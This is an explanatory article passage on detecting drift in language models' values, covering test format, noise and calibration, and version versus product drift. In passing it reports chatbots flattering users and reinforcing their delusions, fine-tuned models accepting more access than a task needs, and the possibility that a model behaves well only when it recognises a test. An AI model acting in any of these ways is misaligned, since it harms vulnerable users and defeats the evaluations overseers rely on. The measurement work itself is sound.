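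The format of a test also affects which values a model appears to hold. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) had five small models choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a friend. They also had the models write arguments about the same dilemmas, starting with those for the most important values. The values a model favoured in its short answers correlated only weakly with those it put first in its long ones. Asking for five arguments instead of ten or twenty also changed the ranking. Switching a test from multiple choice to essays could therefore create the appearance of drift in a model that hasn't changed.

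Testers can limit the ageing of a test by replacing a few questions at a time and running the old and new versions side by side once. Statisticians do much the same when they update the basket of goods in a price index.

### How large a change can a test detect?

Two scores will differ somewhat even when the model, questions and scorer stay the same, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes checking a drift test the way a laboratory would check a scale.

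To check for false signs of change, Kaplan, a computer scientist at Stanford, had every model answer all the questions twice. Each model was the same both times, so the true difference between its two samples was zero. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would accept more access than its task required, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Across 40 models and settings, the test wrongly indicated a change twice, as expected by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

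A measure of a model's values should also respond correctly to known changes in the training data. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The baseline was a model trained only on good advice, not the original model, because fine-tuning itself has effects. For example, Llama refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests after training on only correct medical answers. When all the advice was harmful, its rate of acceptable answers about self-interest was 31 points lower than after training on only good advice.

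The size of the random variation determines the smallest drift that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this was about 3 points for the steadiest model and between 6 and 11 for the others. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Detecting changes in rare behaviour takes far more data, and a study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version of a model to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

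Kaplan reports "no change" as a range that probably contains the true change. When three-quarters of the medical advice Qwen was trained on was harmful, its answers about self-interest stayed within 3 points of those from the model trained on good advice, but only when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower. A developer that shortens a model's reasoning to save money could therefore change the values users see without retraining the model.

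A single overall score can also hide a change in one kind of behaviour. In a first trial, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour after training on entirely harmful advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points. If one of seven measures falls by 18 points and the others do not change, the average falls by less than 3.

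Testing every value separately carries the opposite risk of finding false changes. At the 5% level, about 17 of 339 values would appear to change by chance even if none had changed. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions after the first trial to retest the two behaviours that had moved most. Self-interest still fell, but by 12 points instead of 18.

Random variation in the models' answers caused most of the noise, and the AI scorer caused only 2% to 16% of it. For these models, adding questions would improve the test more than using a better scorer. But the scorer's consistent errors made some results too low. It caught only 77% of the harmful medical answers in a set where the right labels were known, so when it reported that 54% of a model's answers were harmful, the true figure was probably about 70%.

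None of these checks would expose a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. Drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like a test, which suggests that recognition didn't distort these results. Recognition might matter much more for a model that was deliberately hiding something.

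### The same name a few months later

People outside an AI company usually know a model only by its name, and the company can change the model behind it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied long conversations in which another AI model played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories. They counted bad behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing the delusion, and good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help.

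In October 2025, researchers tested ChatGPT-5 through OpenAI's API and compared the results with another project's results from August. Both tests used the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts. Bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour in August, but good behaviour was more common by a similar margin in October.

Of the four sources of change, the users' mix of tasks can't explain the result, because the users were simulated. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, so the scorer was the same. The opening prompts were also the same, but the simulated user's later messages depended on ChatGPT's replies, so a small early difference could grow over 20 turns. However, ChatGPT-4o went through the same procedure and scored about the same both times. This comparison works like a control word in a corpus and makes a fault in the procedure unlikely. The best explanation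 is that OpenAI changed what the name referred to, since the name ended in "latest", which indicated that such changes could happen. The results don't show whether OpenAI retrained the model or only gave it new instructions.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and nobody ran a null test. A reversal this large is unlikely to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain. It also covers only how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users, which is one part of its values.

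Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as on the ChatGPT website, and that it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. A team that used the API one year and the website the next could report a large improvement even if the model had not changed.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a test over 13 months. Language models decided how much to invest in a start-up, and only the founder's name and university varied. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under its old name a year later. That model still favoured graduates of elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk by about a fifth.

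This is unusually clean evidence of change because the pitch was the same each time, no users were involved, and the model's answer was a sum of money, which needed no scorer. Facchini calls it "version drift" when the company serves the same model differently, for instance with new safety filters, and "product drift" when the company replaces or withdraws the model. Users may notice no difference between the two, but someone studying the effects of training needs to know which occurred. They can't tell from the model's answers, so Facchini recommends that companies attach a version record to every response.

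Comparisons between successive editions measure product drift. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications* (2026) tracked moral values across released editions of 14 models. A difference between editions shows that a newer product expresses different values, not that any one model changed while people were using it. The difference can be attributed to the models only if every edition answered the same questions under the same settings and the same scorer judged them all. Kaplan notes that neither this study nor the one on ChatGPT-5 reports the smallest change it could detect.

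Differences in ability further complicate such comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that the values in OpenAI's models converged on an increasingly compact core between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5 in 2025, which they interpret as values solidifying. But GPT-2 could barely follow a question, and a model that answers almost at random will seem to have scattered values. Part of the convergence may only show that newer models understand the questions.

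### Checking a claim of drift

Suppose a company says its assistant has become less caring, because it voiced empathy in 13.2% of chats last year and 6.4% this year. That is a fall of 6.8 points. The following steps would test the claim:

1. Find out what was running on each date. The company's records show that it replaced one version of the model with another and kept the same instructions and reasoning setting. Drift is therefore possible.
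2. Rescore last year's chats with this year's scorer. The company had switched scorers, and the new one finds empathy in 12% of last year's chats. The switch therefore explains 1.2 points of the fall. People should also check some chats from both years without knowing which version wrote them, in case the scorer misreads the new version's style.
3. Split the other 5.6 points by task. According to the new scorer, empathy fell from 27% to 24% of advice chats and stayed at 2% of coding chats, while advice shrank from 40% to 20% of use. The change in mix explains 4.7 points, which leaves 0.9.
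4. Give both versions the same requests. Users may have begun to ask for advice about tax instead of grief, which would lower empathy in advice chats without any drift. On 1,000 fixed requests for advice, the old version voices empathy in 26% of its answers and the new one in 25%.
5. Measure the noise. Repeated runs of the same version show that this test can reliably detect a difference of 4 points. The true change therefore probably lies between a fall of 3.4 points and a rise of 1.4.
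6. Repeat the test with reasoning switched off, and look at other values separately. Any value that seems to have changed needs a second test with new questions.
7. Limit the claim to what is left. If step 6 turns up nothing, the company can say that it found no detectable change in empathy when people ask for advice. It can't rule out the 3-point fall seen in real advice chats, and would need about 1,800 requests to detect one reliably.
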